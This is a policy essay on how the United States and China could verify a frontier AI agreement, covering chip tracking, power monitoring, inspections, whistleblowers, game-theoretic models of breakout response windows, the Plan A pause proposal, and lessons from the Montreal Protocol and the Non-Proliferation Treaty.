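On 24 November 2026, the Safe AI Forum published *US-China Verification of Frontier AI*, a paper by a team of Chinese and Western researchers (Shih, Song and colleagues, 2026). The paper examines how governments could turn broad goals for AI into concrete claims that outsiders can check. For example, "This model is safe" is too vague for an inspector to test, unlike "These chips have only answered users' requests and have not trained a new model".

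Shih and colleagues discuss three complementary kinds of verification, which they call oversight-based, proof-based and infrastructure-based. Interviews would fit best under oversight, cryptographic records under proof, and monitoring devices in data centres under infrastructure. Some methods are more developed than others, and Shih and colleagues want research on them that both countries can trust. Their collaboration shows that Chinese and Western experts can work together on verification, but it does not commit either government to anything.

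An AI limit would also need checks at two levels. Panda distinguishes the International Atomic Energy Agency, which makes sure that civilian nuclear programmes stay civilian, from arms control inspections, in which rival states check each other's weapons. Under an AI agreement, each government would have to supervise its own companies, and its rival would have to check that it did so. The United Nations' *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) notes that the European Union, the United States and China already require developers to report on their own systems, but that self-reporting cannot replace outside oversight.

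| Check | What it observes | What it misses | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chip records | Who made, bought and installed each chip | Smuggled chips and many chips already sold | Factory tracking is feasible now, but remote location checks are new |
| Satellite images | Large buildings with heavy cooling equipment | Small or well-hidden sites | In use now |
| Power data | Large, steady electricity use | Sites with their own generators or a shared meter | Utilities have much of the data, but rivals do not |
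| Data-centre inspection | The number and type of chips | What the chips compute | Possible now if the host agrees |
| Checks on computation | Whether chips did the work their owner declared | Undeclared sites | Small pilots |
| Interviews and whistleblowers | Secret projects that staff know about | Small, loyal teams | Possible within a year |

### Finding the chips

Governments can track chips most easily at the factory. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) point out in *How to Catch a GPU* that the Taiwanese company TSMC makes almost all advanced processors, three firms make the fast memory these processors need, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the most advanced machines for printing chips. Inspectors at a handful of plants could therefore follow each new chip to a registered data centre.

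Chips that companies have already sold are harder to trace. The research group Epoch AI has linked 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to an owner, but has located only 15 per cent of them in specific buildings. Koopmanschap and Barten expect that even a more thorough search would leave about a million chips unaccounted for. On that estimate, the largest hidden cluster could hold roughly a million chips at most, far more than the 10,000 to 100,000 that companies use to train frontier models.

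Officials could also estimate a chip's location by timing its reply to a server in a known place. Signals travel through optical fibre at about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so if a message to the chip and its reply take ten milliseconds in total, the chip is no more than about 1,000 kilometres away. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (2026) suggests trying such methods on American chip exports, where they would be useful immediately, before relying on them in an international agreement.

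Satellites can reliably find data centres that use more than about 10 megawatts, because centres of that size need distinctive cooling equipment. Ten megawatts can power roughly 10,000 H100s, the Nvidia chip that researchers use as a standard unit. The cooling at a centre a tenth of that size looks like a hospital's or a hotel's, and 100 chips fit in a shipping container. The 10-megawatt figure comes from a single study with a small sample, and intelligence agencies may be able to find smaller centres. Even so, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out that a determined state could hide between 10,000 and 100,000 chips.

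Electricity data could reveal much smaller sites. Parshall (2026) calculates in *Detection of dark compute via grid-side power monitoring* that 16 H100s and their cooling use about 26 kilowatts, as much as 20 American homes. The chips run day and night, while most businesses use far less power after closing, so a cluster with its own meter is easy to spot. The Canadian utility BC Hydro used similar data to cut electricity theft, mostly by illegal cannabis growers, by more than 80 per cent.

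A computing cluster that shares an electricity meter with a large factory does not stand out in power records, so inspectors would have to visit the places that might be hiding one. In many of Parshall's scenarios, this would take about 30,000 visits a year, roughly as many as American workplace safety inspectors already make.

These estimates assume that the investigator has a whole country's electricity data, and they exclude sites that generate their own power. The American government could probably obtain the data for the United States. To check on China, it would need records that Chinese officials could falsify and that might reveal how much power every arms factory and military base used. China would worry about giving away secrets, as the Soviet Union did in 1963.

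### Checking what the chips compute

Inspectors in a declared data centre could count chips and compare their serial numbers with factory records, much as arms inspectors did with missiles. But this would not show how the chips are used, since the same chips can train a new model or run an old one. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative points out that, without special tools, even an inspector in the same room as a computer learns essentially nothing about its computations.

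One promising way to check an AI training run is to repeat parts of it. The company deposits a digital fingerprint of the run's code, data and intermediate results. The fingerprint is a short number that changes if anyone alters the files but does not reveal their contents. Devices on the network cables record fingerprints of the traffic between chips. Inspectors choose parts of the run at random and repeat them on a small cluster that both sides trust, and the results should match. If the company had falsified 5 per cent of the parts, repeating 100 of them would expose it more than 99 per cent of the time. Inspectors also use power meters to check the total amount of computing, because chips that do secret work still use electricity.

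*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) combines such methods into six layers of checks. The technical layers are security features inside the chips, network recorders, and sensors such as power meters. The others are whistleblowers, interviews and national intelligence. If fully developed, each layer could verify compliance alone, so a state that wanted to cheat would have to defeat all six. But Baker and colleagues warn that states will probably be able to get around the technical layers until researchers make substantial progress. Features inside the chips also require trust in whoever made them, which would be hard for China when the chips are American.

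Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, judge that states could not verify compliance with rules on data-centre computing today but could after five years of serious effort. They reach this conclusion despite assuming that AI will advance quickly, that companies can train models across many small sites, and that armed forces will want to keep their computing secret. They expect verification of AI in weapons, however, to remain limited even after five years.

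The effort so far is small. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes the company's pilot, which repeats computations on a single rack of Nvidia chips. Another firm, Lucid Computing, is testing its methods against a government-funded team that tries to defeat them and publishes the failures. The measurements in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current* (2026) come from one chip. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (2026) looks for signs of training in a whole facility's power use, but the operator may be able to hide them.

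Lawfare argues, more optimistically, that confidential computing is probably good enough to start with. This feature of existing chips keeps data encrypted during use and can certify which program ran. OpenMined, the UK's AI Security Institute and Anthropic have already tried an approach based on it. But Anthropic was cooperating with a friendly regulator, whereas a state that wanted to cheat would own the building housing the chips and could tamper with them.

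Chinese experts are interested in similar tools. Dong writes in *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises* that cryptography can already prove to an outsider that something happened, without revealing a model's weights or data. If that worked for a whole training run, it would remove much of the conflict between transparency and secrecy.

Daley doubts that better technology will resolve the conflict between inspection and security. Inspectors with more capable AI could detect more cheating, but they could also infer more secrets from the same records. A host would then want to release less, leaving more uncertainty that opponents of the agreement could use to demand more access. Inspectors who know how a data centre gets its power and cooling would also know how to sabotage it.

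In July 2026 more than 1,300 employees of frontier AI companies asked the US government to develop the capacity to slow automated AI research through international coordination. IFP, an American think tank, recommends using the official dialogue with China to prepare verification measures. Governments would then have working tools if they later wanted a limit.

### People who know about a secret project

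Whistleblower programmes need no new technology, and *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) rates human sources as highly feasible within a year. The paper suggests copying the US Securities and Exchange Commission's programme, which gives informants 10 to 30 per cent of the penalties collected and has paid out more than $2 billion since 2010. States could also offer asylum to whistleblowers and their families. Inspectors could interview researchers, as the Chemical Weapons Convention lets them interview plant staff.

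These methods work best against large projects. If each of 200 people had a 1 per cent chance of reporting a secret project in a given year, the chance that at least one would do so would be 87 per cent. With 20 people, it would be 18 per cent. If AI systems did more of the research, a project would need fewer people and would be easier to keep secret.

Even the figure for 200 people may be too optimistic for a repressive state. The Soviet germ weapons programme employed thousands of people but stayed largely hidden until one laboratory director defected in 1989. Scher estimates that only thousands or tens of thousands of people can advance frontier AI, which is more encouraging because intelligence agencies might notice if many of them disappeared from public life.

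### A cap on training, from declaration to suspected breach

A cap on training compute would prohibit any training run that used more than a set number of operations, the basic arithmetic steps a chip performs. The caps that Koopmanschap and Barten compare range from 10²⁴ to 10²⁷ operations, a thousandfold difference. Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) propose the strictest. Their draft agreement would be led by the United States and China and would require states to monitor any cluster of more than 16 H100 chips. Daley considers a weaker agreement, in which states declare large runs and accept monitoring but may train models of any size.

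Suppose the United States and China agree on a cap of 10²⁷. By Parshall's figures, 20,000 H100s would take about two years to reach it, so 100,000 would take about five months. A case might develop like this:

1. A Chinese company registers a data centre with 100,000 chips and declares one training run of 8 × 10²⁶ operations. It says the chips will serve customers for the rest of the year.
2. Inspectors count the chips, compare their serial numbers with factory records, and install power meters and network recorders.
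3. A joint technical body repeats random parts of the training run and compares the declared work with the electricity used.
4. At the end of the year, the meters suggest that the chips did extra work equal to 10 per cent of the data centre's annual capacity.

The data centre can perform 2.5 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so the undeclared work comes to 2.5 × 10²⁶. If the company put all of it into the declared run, the total was 10.5 × 10²⁶, just above the cap. But if the meters could be wrong by 5 per cent of capacity either way, the true total could be from 9.25 to 11.75 × 10²⁶. The company might also have an innocent explanation, such as having to repeat crashed jobs.

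The technical body would first ask for the company's logs. It could then repeat more of the work from the weeks in question and interview engineers in private. Each step would reveal more about the company's methods, so China would have reason to resist even if the company was innocent. If doubts remained, the United States could demand a short-notice inspection of another site, but China might refuse if the site was military.

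American officials might never be certain, and they could not wait indefinitely, because growing compute shortens the time left to act on a finding, as Gan shows. Daley therefore wants the parties to agree beforehand on what counts as a significant breach and what the consequences would be. A safety margin would also help. If companies could declare no more than 6 × 10²⁶ operations, even the highest reading in this case would have stayed below the cap. However, honest companies would then have to train smaller models than the cap was meant to allow.

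### Why a cap becomes harder to enforce

Better algorithms reduce the compute needed to reach a given level of ability. Barnett cites estimates that this requirement falls by a factor of between 3 and 60 each year. At the slowest rate, a model that needs 20,000 chips today would need about 2,200 in two years. Those chips would use less than 4 megawatts, well below what satellites reliably detect. At the fastest rate, about 330 chips would be enough after one year.

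The parties could keep lowering the cap, but they would then have to monitor many more sites. They could also restrict research on better algorithms, but compliance would be harder to check. Scher cites a finding that developers used the equivalent of fewer than eight H100 chips to develop about half the innovations behind two leading models, Llama 3 and DeepSeek-V3. He considers clusters that small effectively undetectable. But many ideas that work in small experiments fail in large ones, so researchers who wanted to advance the frontier would eventually need more chips. Restrictions on research would also intrude on universities and individual scientists much more than counting chips would.

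Developers can also divide a training run among many small sites that exchange results periodically, and each site might be too small to require registration. This makes satellite images much less useful, but a run that needed 20,000 chips would take 1,250 sites of 16 chips each, and inspectors or informants would have to find only one to start an investigation. Barnett suggests limiting the memory of unregistered clusters, which would restrict the size of the models they could train.

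Inspectors under the INF Treaty could watch a crew destroy a missile and know that it was gone, but anyone with access to an AI model's files can copy them. Barnett argues that a government might be unable to prove it had deleted every copy, even if it had. A cap on training therefore works only until someone trains a dangerous model. After that, the parties would have to monitor every cluster that could run it, even those with only a few chips.

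## How quickly a secret AI advance must be answered

Detection deters cheating only if someone can still respond in time. A 1989 US government paper on verifying START treated collecting information, judging whether cheating mattered and having countermeasures ready as separate problems. A few hidden missiles would hardly have changed the balance between arsenals of thousands, so either superpower could have taken months to respond. A breakout in AI, meaning a secret or sudden advance beyond what an agreement allows, might bring a decisive advantage much sooner. The time a state has to respond before that happens is its response window. The economist Li Gan models how long this window would be and why it would shrink.

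### Catching up with a country that has stopped

In Gan's main example, a leading country and a follower six months behind agree to stop improving their AI for 36 months while continuing safety research. The leader's models have just learned to automate machine-learning engineering. Capability, *F*, is 0 at that point and reaches 1 when AI surpasses human scientists in every field. At full speed the leader would get from 0 to 1 in 18 months, according to

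d*F*/d*t* = φ(*F*) × (*xK*)^½,

where *K* is the leader's compute and *x* is the share of it that goes to making models more capable. The square root means that four times the compute only doubles the pace. The term φ(*F*) stands for the help that AI gives to AI research, and it grows tenfold between 0 and 1. Compute doubles every six months.

The follower advances through its own research and through diffusion, the spread of ideas from the leader. Diffusion closes 10.6 per cent of the remaining gap each month and at first supplies 81 per cent of the follower's progress. If the leader stops, the follower has less and less to copy, and its own research has to do the rest. With a gap *G*, a diffusion rate δ and own research at a constant speed *a*, it catches up after

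*T* = (1/δ) × ln(1 + δ*G*/*a*)

months. If diffusion starts out about four times as fast as the follower's own research, a six-month lead lasts about 12 months. A leader that paused alone would therefore have about a year before it fell behind.

If both countries pause, the gap between them stays the same, but both keep installing chips. The later the follower breaks the agreement, the more compute it has for its secret programme and the faster it catches up. Catching up takes 12 months if it breaks out at the start of the pause, 8.61 months if it waits a year and 5.74 months if it waits two. If inspectors took ten months to discover a breakout, the leader would still have two months to restart its own programme if the breakout came at the start of the pause, but if it came a year later, the follower would already have overtaken the leader.

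### What deterrence costs

Gan gives each country a payoff of 2.5 if both keep the agreement and 1.0 if both race. If one country breaks the agreement and the other doesn't respond, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. Without monitoring, this is a prisoner's dilemma, so both race.

Monitoring changes the sum. If inspectors would discover a breakout at an average rate of *m* per month, the chance that they do so within a window of *w* months is 1 − e^(−*mw*). The other country then resumes development, and the cheater gets the racing payoff of 1.0. Write *C* for cooperating, *R* for racing and *A* for an unanswered breakout. A country complies if

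e^(−*mw*) × (*A* − *R*) ≤ *C* − *R*,

which with these payoffs requires *m* to be at least 0.383/*w*. The shorter the window, the more monitoring the agreement needs.

Monitoring also costs each country *km*, and neither will pay more than it gains from cooperating, *C* − *R*. With a gain of 1.5 and a *k* of 27, *m* can be at most 0.056. An agreement is possible only if the monitoring that deters a breakout costs no more than this gain:

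*k* × ln[(*A* − *R*)/(*C* − *R*)] / *w* ≤ *C* − *R*.

The window must therefore be at least 6.89 months. The follower's catch-up time falls to that level at month 18.9.

| Month of the pause | Follower's catch-up time (months) | Monitoring needed (*m*) | Payoff from cooperating, after monitoring costs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 12.00 | 0.032 | 1.64 |
| 6 | 10.25 | 0.037 | 1.49 |
| 12 | 8.61 | 0.045 | 1.30 |
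| 18 | 7.10 | 0.054 | 1.04 |
| 24 | 5.74 | 0.067 | 0.70 |

At month 24, inspectors could still deter a breakout, but both countries would rather race, for a payoff of 1.0, than pay for the inspections.

In the model, a small amount of monitoring is enough to deter a breakout, but it gives inspectors only a 32 per cent chance of discovering one in time. A government that tried anyway would succeed about two times in three. Cutting its chance of success to 10 per cent at the start of the pause would take six times as much monitoring and cost each country 5.2 in the model's units, more than three times its gain from cooperating. An agreement with the lighter monitoring therefore deters a government that calculates as the model assumes, but offers little protection against one that overrates its chances.

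Even sufficient monitoring does not guarantee cooperation. If each country expects the other to break out, both do, so mutual racing remains an equilibrium.

Small changes in the example move the final date a long way:

| Change to the example | Last month in which cooperation is possible |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Both countries do the same safety research and verify it | 25.5 |
| Monitoring costs half as much | 31.8 |
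| Monitoring costs twice as much | Never possible |
| The leader needs one month to restart | 14.8 |
| The leader needs two months to restart | 10.9 |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| The follower has as much compute as the leader | Never possible |

Gan's simulations suggest that matched safety research cuts the risk of catastrophe during and after a mutual pause by about a third. This raises the payoff from cooperation from 2.5 to 2.6, so a breakout is less tempting and both countries will spend more to prevent one. If monitoring costs half as much, cooperation lasts until month 31.8. The game no longer applies after that, because so little of the pause remains that the leader would restart on schedule before the follower could catch up.

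### How much depends on assumptions

The payoffs and the cost of monitoring are not based on evidence, and Gan calls the dates conditional boundaries rather than estimates of how long a treaty would last. The six-month lag and the 12-month catch-up time are judgements from AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier*, published in August 2026. The shrinking of the window is more robust than any of the dates, because it depends only on a fixed gap and growing compute. Doubling the time the leader would need to get from 0 to 1 moves the final month only from 18.9 to 19.1.

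The example also treats being overtaken as a decisive loss. Yet if the follower broke out on the first day and the leader waited the full 36 months, the leader would still reach a capability of 1 first, at month 39.6. The breakout is worth attempting only if the follower can use a temporary lead, perhaps to disable the leader's data centres. Gan also fixes the leader's own breakout window at 12 months. If that window shrinks with compute too, the final date could move forward to month 12.4.

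The similarity of the two countries may matter most for the United States and China. If the follower had as much compute as the leader but was still six months behind, it would catch up in 4.4 months instead of 12. An agreement would still be possible if the cost of monitoring were halved, because the countries would then need a window of only 3.45 months.

Monitoring may not be expensive. In a summary of an interview about the AI Futures Project's plan, Rodriguez and Cox put the initial hardware at less than $10 billion and the added cost of each new data centre at 0.1 to 1 per cent. But Gan's *k* leaves out the secrets that inspectors might learn. A government that also counted the loss of those secrets could easily reach the case in which no agreement is possible.

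### Plan A and its five-year pause

The AI Futures Project is a forecasting group best known for *AI 2027*, a scenario of a runaway AI race. On 9 July 2026 it published a proposal, Plan A, which the group's *AI 2040* describes as a recommendation rather than a prediction. In Plan A's scenario, the United States and China reach an agreement in 2029, pause in 2035 when AI matches top human experts, and resume in 2040. Thomas Larsen, one of the plan's writers, told Axios (*First look*, 2026) that development should take perhaps a decade instead of a year.

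Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing Plan A* (2026), a sympathetic account whose author contributed some of the plan's text, explains how the pause would work. The two countries would control the supply of new chips and move existing ones to data centres that each side could audit. They would then raise a shared limit on AI capability. During the pause, huge numbers of expert-level AI systems would work on making more powerful AI safe. The pause is not meant to last for many decades, partly because arms agreements tend to break down and partly because some chips would stay hidden.

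Plan A's five-year pause, at 60 months, is more than three times as long as the 18.9 months in Gan's main example, so on those numbers it fails the test. But Plan A has total compute growing by roughly 25 to 100 per cent a year between 2034 and 2040, whereas in Gan's example it quadruples every year. Compute grows about ninefold in the first 18.9 months of Gan's pause. At Plan A's rates, the same growth would take between a little over three years and more than nine. As a rough guide, then, the five-year pause could pass the test at the slower rates and fail at the faster ones.

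Other features of Plan A would shorten the time available to respond to a secret advance. Companies would have to publish their algorithms, and China would nearly catch up with the United States in compute, so the two countries would become closer in capability. When countries are equally capable, any secret advance immediately puts the cheater ahead. Gan finds that an agreement between such countries can start only if a breakout must build a lead of at least 6.89 months to be decisive. Plan A also pauses at a much higher level of capability, where the same compute produces faster research.

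A secret project run on hidden chips poses a different danger from the misuse of declared data centres. The plan's estimate, quoted in the discussion of *Additional research for Plan A*, is that China could divert between 0.1 and 1.4 per cent of the world's AI compute if it began a year before the deal. Astral Codex Ten reports that a project with 1.5 per cent would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage. If inspectors also sent every new chip to an audited site, the hidden stock could not grow, and the main reason for Gan's shrinking window would no longer apply to such a project.

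Declared data centres would keep growing, and a government could seize its own. In Forethought's *Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson compares this compute to dry wood stacked in a city threatened by fire. In the scenario, compute grows about a hundredfold by 2033 and another hundredfold by 2040. The plan's writers think each tenfold increase would make runaway AI progress about five times faster. Progress that would have taken a year could therefore take two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Gan's square-root rule implies a smaller effect, but the year would still shrink to under four days by 2040.

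A commenter on the LessWrong version of *Plan A's problem with dry tinder* objects that some steps take a fixed time. If an experiment needs a week, more chips won't finish it in a day. That is a good reason to doubt the figure of one day. But even if the process took a month, governments would have to discover the breach, agree on what it meant and respond within weeks.

### Ways to lengthen the window

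Limiting the growth of compute addresses the problem directly. Davidson would start by banning new data centres and chip factories while letting software improve slowly. Plan A instead restricts algorithms and lets compute grow, because better software, unlike a data centre, can leak to hidden projects. Davidson also accepts that making AI more capable with larger models whose reasoning people can read is probably safer than doing so with new methods that hide it.

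His best argument is that governments could relax an initial limit on chips if inspections worked well, but would find it very hard to demolish data centres they had spent ten years building. *Additional research for Plan A* concedes that a version based on limiting compute would be easier to enforce. The draft agreement by Scher and colleagues, which strictly caps training, would also restrict dangerous research.

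The leader could also guard its ideas better. In Gan's model, halving the rate of diffusion lengthens the catch-up time from 12 to 14.9 months, and slowing the follower's own research by a quarter lengthens it to 13.5 months. If these steps entrench the leader's advantage, they may make the follower less willing to cooperate. If the follower expected only 45 per cent of control after a race instead of half, it would gain less from the agreement, and cooperation would end at month 10.8.

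Faster preparation also helps, because each month the leader needs to restart shortens the agreement by about four months. But a government that keeps its researchers and chips ready to restart is also well placed to break the agreement itself, and its rival may not be able to tell whether it is preparing to answer a violation or to commit one.

### Responses that a cheater would believe

In Gan's main example, a country can respond only by resuming development. It does so if the influence it would recover outweighs the extra expense and risk of catastrophe. With the example's payoffs, it gets 1.0 by resuming and 0.6 by waiting, so its threat to resume is believable.

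The leader's threat to race in response is less credible if a race is very dangerous. Gan's simulations, which are separate from the payoffs in the game, give an 80 per cent chance of catastrophe if both countries race from the start. At that level of risk, the leader would rather let the follower get ahead than join in, so no amount of monitoring deters a breakout. About six months of safety research would make a race survivable enough for the threat to work, but monitoring would become too expensive after month 10.4, so the countries could sustain an agreement for only about four months. Governments that see AI as extremely dangerous may therefore be the least able to threaten to end a pause, even though they have the most reason to agree to one.

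Plan A relies on a harsher response, a form of sabotage that both sides agree to in advance. The United States would put most of its data centres in Mongolia and China would put most of its own in Canada, so that each could destroy the other's. The chips would also stop working without regular coded messages from the rival country.

Davidson doubts that either country would carry it out. If the United States broke the agreement, China could destroy the American data centres only by accepting the loss of its own. It would also have to destroy chip factories and robots, or the United States could rebuild quickly, so both countries would lose most of their industry. American engineers might already have copied the new models to safety. And because each country would keep some older chips in reserve, China's compute would drop from about half of America's to about a tenth. Barnett is more hopeful,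 reasoning that leaders worried enough to restrain their own AI would probably be worried enough to enforce the limit. That may be true of the leaders who sign, but their successors would have to make the decision, possibly within days.

Davidson suggests letting highly reliable AI systems bomb the data centres without human approval. This would remove the hesitation, but a false alarm could destroy much of the world economy. It would also contradict the understanding on human involvement in military decisions that Bessent described in November. Withholding the coded messages is a more credible threat, because a government can resume them if it turns out to be wrong, but a cheater might have disabled the mechanism beforehand.

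Sanctions are another reversible response. Gan's game does not include them, but if a country caught in time also lost 0.5 through sanctions, the agreement would need a window of only 5.4 months instead of 6.89, and cooperation would last until after month 25. This assumes the other country would impose sanctions even though they would hurt its own firms. Sanctions would also do little against a country that already had a decisive lead. Barnett thinks diplomatic and economic pressure could manage a small number of states that refused to have their chips tracked, a much easier case than a breach by one of the two leading powers.

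Suspending benefits would be quicker if the agreement had created them. Plan A offers other countries data centres, access to AI systems and a share of the wealth in return for following the rules, and governments could withdraw any of these in stages. For an ambiguous breach, such as a training run that may have slightly exceeded a cap, they could stop new chip deliveries until the company opened its logs. Somebody would still have to decide whether a breach had occurred. A critical essay that shares the plan's title, *AI 2040*, objects that Plan A describes in great detail how to make compute visible but contains no procedures for making decisions.

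## Building an agreement that many states would join and keep

Plan A offers benefits to other countries because nobody can order a sovereign state to join a treaty or keep to it. In *Environment and Statecraft*, Barrett, the economist behind the Magdeburg experiment, argues that treaties therefore have to change incentives so that states gain by cooperating, and that most fail to do this.

### Joining, complying and making a difference

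Barrett (2008), in *Climate treaties and the imperative of enforcement*, sets three requirements for a climate treaty. Countries must join it, members must comply, and the rules must change what members do. A treaty can easily meet one or two of these. Almost every country joined the climate convention of 1992 and complied perfectly, but it did not require anyone to cut emissions. The Kyoto Protocol of 1997 did require cuts from some rich countries. The United States never ratified it, and Canada ratified it but was 30 per cent above its target in 2005.

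Kyoto's penalty for missing a target was a larger cut in the next period. A country could avoid the penalty by insisting on a generous new target first, or by missing the new target too. The World Trade Organization works better because the injured country imposes the penalty. After the United States put tariffs on steel in 2002, the European Union prepared tariffs on American goods such as Florida citrus, and President Bush lifted his own before they took effect. Resuming AI development in response to a breach is a worse punishment than a tariff because it increases the danger for everyone.

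An invented example shows what a trade penalty can do. Suppose each of 100 equal countries can adopt a limit at a cost of 12, and each country that adopts it gives every country, including itself, a benefit of 0.3. If all of them join, each gains 30 and pays 12, for a net gain of 18. But a country that drops out still gets 29.7 from the others' efforts and pays nothing, so countries leave and the agreement collapses.

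Now suppose that members stop trading certain goods with non-members, and that each lost trading partner costs a country 0.4. If one country drops out and 99 members remain, the dropout ends up with −9.9 and would rather have stayed in. The first country to join, however, would lose 99 partners. A country is better off joining only once 65 others have joined. If financial help or a cheap substitute reduced the cost of the limit from 12 to 4, that threshold would fall to 55. Real countries differ in size, so a few large markets can have the same effect as dozens of small ones.

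Ruhr University Bochum's *Coordination vs. Voluntarism and Enforcement in Sustaining International Environmental Cooperation* (2021), lecture slides on Barrett's later work, gives the general finding that states struggle to enforce cooperation but find it fairly easy to coordinate, and that a trade ban can turn an enforcement problem into a coordination problem.

### How the Montreal Protocol attracted members

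The Montreal Protocol of 1987 phased out chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) and other chemicals that destroy the ozone layer, which blocks most of the sun's ultraviolet light. From 1 January 1990, UNEP's *Article 4* required members to ban imports of the main chemicals from non-members. Inside Climate News' *Why the Paris Climate Agreement Might be Doomed to Fail* explains that as more countries joined, the market open to outsiders shrank until staying out made little sense.

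Barrett notes that members never had to impose the ban. The threat was credible because carrying it out was in their own interest: it would have kept production from moving to countries outside the treaty. Members also considered banning goods made with the chemicals but not containing them, such as electronics cleaned with CFCs, but dropped the idea after experts judged it unworkable.

Under the Montreal Protocol, poorer countries received help as well as threats. More than 140 of them could wait an extra ten years before starting their cuts, according to *Learning from the Montreal Protocol* (Nanyangwe-Moyo, Fezza and colleagues, 2024). From 1990 a fund paid their compliance costs, and rich countries had put $2.27 billion into it by July 2007. India, which had been planning to make more CFCs, held out at first but joined in 1992.

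Industry had a reason to cooperate too. The companies that made CFCs were best placed to make the replacements, and the treaty created a market for those replacements by closing the market for CFCs.

Members could also tighten the rules quickly. Expert panels regularly reviewed the science, and a two-thirds majority could speed up the cuts for a chemical already on the list without every country having to ratify again. By 1998 members had adjusted or amended the protocol seven times. Fast changes would matter even more for AI, because a limit on compute could be out of date within a year.

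Protecting the ozone layer was an unusually easy case for international cooperation. *On the preconditions for large-scale collective action* lists conditions that helped: a danger that people could understand, scientific agreement, reasonable substitutes, and benefits so large that some powerful countries would have gained by acting alone. Even so, compliance was not perfect. In 2018 scientists reported that emissions of one banned CFC were rising, and others later traced much of the increase to eastern China. Emissions fell after China acted against illegal producers. Scientists could detect this cheating from air samples, but AI training leaves no comparable trace.

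### What the Non-Proliferation Treaty offered

The Non-Proliferation Treaty had to offer states a reason to give up a weapon that others would keep. In return, it affirmed their right to civilian nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promised to negotiate in good faith towards disarmament. Nearly every country eventually joined. India, Israel and Pakistan never did, and North Korea announced its withdrawal in 2003.

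West Germany and Japan could do without nuclear weapons partly because the United States had promised to defend them. Access to reactors was probably not the main reason. A country asked to forgo frontier AI might likewise want protection against AI-enabled attacks more than cheap chatbots.

The treaty also reserved its benefits for members less consistently than the Montreal Protocol did. In 2008 the main suppliers of nuclear technology exempted India, a non-member, from their export restrictions, so India could buy civilian technology while keeping its weapons. A member can also leave the treaty with three months' notice and keep the knowledge it has gained.

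The bargain is now under strain. *The 11th NPT Review Conference ends with a whimper* (Goodman, 2026) reports that the members' conference in May deadlocked over Iran. The 2015 and 2022 conferences had also deadlocked over a single regional issue. *The fault lines that persist six months on* (Khotcholava, 2026) describes continuing disputes six months later over disarmament, non-proliferation and peaceful uses, the three parts of the original bargain. A two-tier AI agreement could cause the same resentment if the leading countries kept their most capable systems and did not fulfil their promises to the rest.

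### What an AI agreement could give or withhold

| Benefit for members | How easily members could withhold it | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Advanced chips | Fairly easily, since few companies make them | Smuggling, and Chinese chips that keep improving |
| Use of frontier models | Easily, if the developer runs the model itself | Open models only months behind |
| Safety research | Easily, but members would seldom want to | Everyone is safer if rivals have it |
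| Entry to markets | Easily for AI services, but hardly at all for goods made with AI | Little AI trade between the United States and China |

For AI, advanced chips are the closest equivalent to the chemicals in the Montreal Protocol. Belfield's (2025) *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* proposes a Secure Chips Agreement under which a country could import advanced chips only if an international agency had certified its rules for frontier AI. Members that limited AI at home would have a reason to enforce this, because companies might otherwise move their data centres to countries without limits.

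American policy withholds chips but offers no such exchange. A rule that took effect on 19 November 2026 requires licences for advanced chips in data centres that supply significant computing power to Chinese companies, according to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026). Chinese laboratories had used foreign data centres to get around earlier controls. The Business Times' *US chip curbs, distillation crackdown threaten Chinese AI model development* (2026) reports, citing unnamed sources, that Moonshot expects the time between its major releases to double, to a year or more, if it loses access to foreign data centres completely.

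The rule may therefore slow Chinese companies, but China can't regain access to the chips by limiting its own AI. Under the Montreal Protocol, by contrast, a country could escape the trade ban by joining. The United States also can't threaten to take away chips it already withholds, although it could offer to allow some sales in return for inspections. Supporters of the rule would reply that its purpose is to keep China behind, and that allowing sales would defeat that purpose.

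The offer will lose value as China makes better chips. *Artificial Intelligence Arms Control Would be a Disastrous Mistake* (Dodge and Hochberg, 2026) cites estimates that the West's control over key inputs has a half-life of five to ten years. China can also retaliate. It processes most of the world's rare earths, which many electronic products need, and restricted exports of them during its trade dispute with the United States in 2025.

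Access to models would appeal most to countries that cannot build their own. A developer that runs a model on its own computers can cut off a user at once, but a country that loses access can switch to an open Chinese model. The threat of losing access would work much better if China were a member of the agreement and its companies also withheld their best models.

Restricting market entry has the same problem that defeated the broader Montreal ban. A government can stop companies from selling an uncertified model as a service, but it can hardly tell whether a foreign company used that model to design an engine or write an accounting program. American and Chinese AI companies also sell little in each other's countries, so the restriction would mainly influence third countries and their firms.

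Safety research is a poor reward for complying with an agreement, because members want outsiders to have it too. Members could share it with outsiders, except where it would also help a rival build more capable systems.

AI has no obvious equivalent of the CFC substitutes. The nearest might be specialised systems, or today's models improved slowly, if these provided most of the economic benefit with less danger. Companies that sold them could then profit from a limit on larger models. Governments that mainly wanted military superiority would find them a poor substitute.

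### Two powers, inspectors, scientists or the United Nations

| Form | Members | Powers | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two-power core, widened later | The United States and China, then others | Binding limits, backed by chips and markets | Others may reject rules they did not write |
| Technical inspectorate | States that accept inspections | Audits, certification and perhaps a right to halt training | Governments must give it access and accept its findings |
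| Scientific panel | Experts from many countries | Assessments of the evidence | Governments can ignore it |
| UN negotiation | Almost every state | General rules and wide legitimacy | Slow, and often open to a veto |

Starting with an agreement between the United States and China is the quickest route to limits that matter. *US China trade talks should pave way for AI safety treaty* proposes that Trump and Xi sign a treaty that would restrict AI only when models came too close to posing a global threat, and predicts that the rest of the world would follow. A precedent is the 1963 nuclear test ban, which three governments negotiated and more than 100 soon signed. But most of those countries had no tests to give up, and France and China, which did, refused to sign. An AI agreement would need to offer more to countries with their own AI ambitions.

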